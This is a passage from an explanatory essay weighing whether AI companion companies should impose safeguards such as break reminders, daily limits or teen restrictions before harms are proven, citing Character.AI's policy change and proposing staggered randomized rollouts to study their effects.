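The main argument for acting before there is proof is that proof takes a long time. A harm that takes two years to appear will take even longer to prove, and hundreds of millions of people will use the product in the meantime. Companies hold much of the evidence and may have little reason to release it, so waiting for proof would reward them for not investigating. Some precautions, such as reminders to take a break, are also inexpensive and easy to reverse. Character.AI acted without waiting for proof, and Fortune reports that it did so at least partly because of regulators' inquiries.

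Precautions can also do harm. The Reddit studies suggest that abrupt removal distresses people, and a bioethicist quoted by KQED feared that Character.AI's restriction might put some teenagers at risk of self-harm. The company says it phased in the change and offered mental health resources for that reason. An isolated man who loses his only daily conversation may not find another. A rushed rule may also target the wrong thing. Limits on friendliness would do little good if the problem is talking about one's troubles every day, as the British trial tentatively suggests.

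Waiting makes most sense for bans that would take a comfort away from many people, and least for warnings, crisis support and access to data. Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more after disruptions when the company gave users no practical help with the transition. So a company that has to remove something can at least let users export their conversations or keep the old model for a while.

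A company can also test a safeguard while introducing it. If it has already decided to introduce a daily limit, it could give the limit to a randomly chosen half of its consenting adult users six months before the rest, and ask both halves about their mood, sleep and friendships throughout. Everyone would eventually get the limit, and the company would have run a trial of it, perhaps with tens of thousands of people. Introducing the limit for everyone on the same day would permanently rule out that comparison.
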